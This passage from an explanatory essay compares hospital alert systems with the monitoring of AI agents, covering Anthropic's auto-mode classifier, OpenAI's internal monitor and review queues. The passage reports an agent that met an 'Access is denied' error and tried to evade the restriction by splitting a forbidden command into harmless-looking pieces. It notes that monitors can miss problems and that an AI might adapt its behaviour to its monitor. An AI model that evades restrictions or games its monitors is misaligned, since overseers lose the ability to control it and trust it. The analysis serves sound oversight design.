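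Only the user knows what she meant, which suggests that her attention is better spent on clarifying her intentions than on approving commands. She can answer a question such as "did you mean to delete the branches on the shared server too?", whereas deciding whether to allow a command is the classifier's job. This may also be part of the reason why users reject so many plans and so few commands, since they can compare the intentions in an agent's plan with their own.

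Anthropic has also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but the gap could appear even if auto mode is no safer. The safety systems may flag auto mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, which would lower the share with serious harm. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

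Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who were skipping permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sound as long as such changes are rare enough for people to review properly. A developer who has already approved 50 trivial changes that day is in the same position as the testers.

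### Flagged sessions at OpenAI

OpenAI took a different approach with the coding agents its own staff use. After each session ends, a monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviews the agent's commands and written reasoning within 30 minutes, assigns a severity level, and sends suspicious sessions to people. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) covers five months and tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions reached the moderate level, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real session reached the highest level, which is for behaviour such as a model pursuing a coherent hidden plan.

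A thousand flags in five months is about seven a day, which two or three people could review at two hours per flag. Even if every flag had been false, the false positive rate would have been at most 0.01%, a thousand times lower than in the example above. The monitor therefore avoids the long queue in that example. It also avoids leaving reviewers with almost nothing to find, because the deliberate tests give them some real targets.

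A monitor may raise few flags because problems are rare or because it misses many of them. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure confidently how many problems its monitor misses in real traffic, though it reports that the monitor flagged every session that employees had separately complained about. That is encouraging, but employees tend to notice the obvious cases, and the evidence is weaker if they reported only a few. If they reported ten, a monitor that catches only 74% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching all of them.

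The monitor also did not cover a small share of traffic, less than 0.1%, mostly from custom setups. For ten million sessions, 0.1% is 10,000, ten times the number flagged. Unusual behaviour may also be most likely in custom setups.

The flags did lead to changes. In one session, an agent that met an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction, including splitting a forbidden command into harmless-looking pieces, before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which reduced such incidents but did not end them. Rewriting the instructions is like correcting the hospital order form that produced the San Francisco overdose, and it prevents more harm than handling each case separately.

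By October 2026 the system had more steps between the agent and the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes that read signals inside the model, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. Each layer can remove false flags but can also drop real ones. If every layer passed on 95% of the real problems it received, independently of the others, about 81% would reach a person. At 90% each, about 66% would. Anthropic's two stages show the same loss on a smaller scale.

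### Security alerts, code comments and bug reports

AI use also creates work for people who didn't ask for it. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in SOCs rose 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. A team that got 100 such alerts in February would have had about 785 in June, some 46 of them genuine. At ten minutes each, review time would have grown from 17 hours to 131. The 5.8% depends on what the analysts counted as noise. An approved agent that reads a password file as part of its job looks a lot like a credential thief, and an alert about it would be what Alahmadi and colleagues call a benign trigger.

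Some teams have a model comment on every proposed change to their code. Judging the model by the share of comments that developers act on has all the faults of an override rate. A comment can be correct but trivial, like the two-thirds of alerts at Erlangen that were true but irrelevant to the patient. A developer may dismiss a comment and fix the problem an hour later, as doctors sometimes override an alert and then adjust the dose, or make a pointless change just to close the comment quickly. Blind checks of a sample of dismissed comments would be more useful, especially with separate results for each type of comment, since a model may be good at spotting missing error checks and useless on style.

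Bug reports from strangers are harder to deal with. Many open-source programs depend on a few maintainers, some of them volunteers, who read whatever people send. Somebody who doesn't understand the program can use a language model to produce a detailed and plausible report in minutes, and a maintainer may need an hour to find that the bug doesn't exist. The sender's incentives resemble those of the companies that sell interaction rules to hospitals. The sender loses almost nothing by sending a false report and may get credit or a cash reward for a true one, so it makes sense to send reports that are very unlikely to be right. If a maintainer gets 60 reports a week and three are real, she spends 57 hours on the false ones, at an hour each.

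Maintainers can shift the work of checking back to reporters by accepting only reports that come with a small program that triggers the bug. Software can then run the program and reject the report if the bug doesn't appear. The rule would exclude some honest reporters who can't write such a program, and bugs that appear only on particular machines. It also wouldn't help a maintainer whose 60 reports are all real because AI tools have become good at finding bugs. Like Capita, she has far too little time, even at 100% precision.

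### Where the comparison holds

An AI flagger can raise the same low-value flag repeatedly, as hospital alert systems do. If it marks every analysis with deleted rows, it will flag a team's standard method for removing duplicates each time an agent uses it. Like the software at Erlangen that warned about sitagliptin without checking the dose, the flagger lacks one fact about local practice. The right remedy is for someone to supply that fact, not to lower the flagger's sensitivity.

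Missed flaws are as hard to find in AI output as they are elsewhere. In the example with 50 flawed results, 10 of the 865 unflagged ones are flawed. Checking a random 100 of these would take 200 hours and would find no flawed results about 29% of the time. If only one result in 1,000 were flawed, a random check would be very unlikely to find a miss. Testing with planted flaws takes less work, and AI reduces the work further because a model can write thousands of flawed results in an afternoon. However, planted flaws may not resemble real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of the artificial data leaks but 17% of the real overreaching actions. These were different kinds of danger, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a team that had tested only the artificial set would have had a much more favorable view of its classifier.

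### Where it fails

#### The base rate is a guess

A hospital's mix of patients and drugs changes slowly, so its base rate for a given interaction, once someone has measured it, stays useful for years. The share of flawed AI results can change with every new model, every new type of task and every rewrite of the instructions. A team can try to work it out from the flagger's own output. If F is the share of results flagged, then with the same letters as before,

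b = (F − f) / (s − f)

In the example, F is 13.5%, f is 10% and s is 80%, which gives the correct base rate of 5%. But the estimate is very sensitive to f, the false positive rate. A team that believes f is 8% will calculate a base rate of 7.6%, and one that believes it is 12% will get 2.2%. Teams seldom know f that precisely, because measuring it means having people review sound results. The formula is most useful for noticing changes. If the share flagged jumps from 13.5% to 20% in the week after a new model arrives, either the results have changed or the flagger performs differently on them, and someone should investigate.

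#### A check can take hours

Reviewing AI output is more like a SOC analyst's work than a doctor's response to a familiar drug alert. A reviewer can't tell in seconds whether an agent's statistical analysis is sound, especially when it is well written and confidently explained. Quick dismissals are therefore much weaker evidence of good judgement than they are in a hospital, and a log of review times is more informative. If reviews that used to take two hours now take ten minutes and the flagger hasn't changed, the reviewers have probably stopped checking.

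Busy people also tend to leave review until last. Like the doctor, the reviewer usually has other work to do, and like the analyst, she can leave a flag unanswered. A team that wants reviews done has to decide who does them and what happens to a result while it waits. Without those decisions, flags can end up like Medibank's alerts, which the regulator says went to a shared email address.

#### Software can do much of the checking

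A team can check an AI agent's code by running tests, and can have several other agents redo a flagged analysis from the raw data. If those agents reach the same result, the team can clear the flag without human review. Clinicians can't check a drug interaction alert this way, because they can't repeat a patient's treatment under identical conditions.

Suppose the new agents reproduce 90% of the flagged results that were sound, and wrongly confirm 20% of the flawed ones by repeating the original mistake. The table applies these rates to the 135 flags in the first example, and adds a version in which the agents repeat the mistake 60% of the time.

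| | Flags left for people | Hours of review | Precision | Flawed results that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rerun | 135 | 270 | 30% | 10 |
| Rerun, same mistake 20% of the time | about 42 | 83 | 77% | 18 |
| Rerun, same mistake 60% of the time | about 26 | 51 | 63% | 34 |

With a 20% repeat rate, two reviewers can check nearly the whole queue. They find about 31 flawed results a week, compared with the 12 they had time to find without the rerun. The rerun clearly helps a team that is short of reviewers, but not one with the seven people needed to check all 135 flags, because it lets eight more flawed results pass.

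Some checks, such as compiling a program or having a computer verify a proof, don't depend on another model's judgement. They make the best flags because almost none are false. But they cover only what someone has managed to specify, so a program can pass every test and still do something nobody wanted.

#### The checker may share the producer's mistakes

The last row of the table shows what happens if the agents that redo the work tend to make the same mistakes as the agent that did it. Thirty-four of the 50 flawed results get through, more than three times as many as without the rerun. The team would have little chance of noticing, because its reviewers have the shortest queue of the three cases and most of their flags are real, so the system appears to work well on every figure that comes from the queue.

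The checker and the producer are likely to make the same mistakes when they are the same model or were trained on much the same data. If both get a statistical method wrong in the same way, the checker won't flag the producer's misuse of it. Similarly, analysts who all believe that one type of alert is harmless won't catch each other's mistakes about it. An AI system might also adapt its behaviour to its monitor, which a drug order can't do.

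A team can make the checker's errors more independent by changing what the checker receives. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but neither the agent's explanations nor the output of its commands. The agent therefore can't persuade it with a plausible excuse, and instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page never reach it. Including the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions. The drawback of leaving them out is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

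Another option is to use evidence that comes from neither model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for unknown faults in its models by analysing how users respond to them. An annoyed user may have information that the model lacks, such as that the recommended command failed. The method can therefore pick up faults that nobody thought to test for, much as tracing back from a harmed patient can. But users react only to faults they notice, so a wrong answer that pleases them goes unflagged.

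People can be an independent check too, but this needs testing, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught hardly any of the commands that the classifier missed. They saw the same line of text as the classifier and had no other information. A reviewer is more likely to catch what the software missed if she knows something it doesn't, for example if she ran the experiment last year and remembers roughly what the answer should be.
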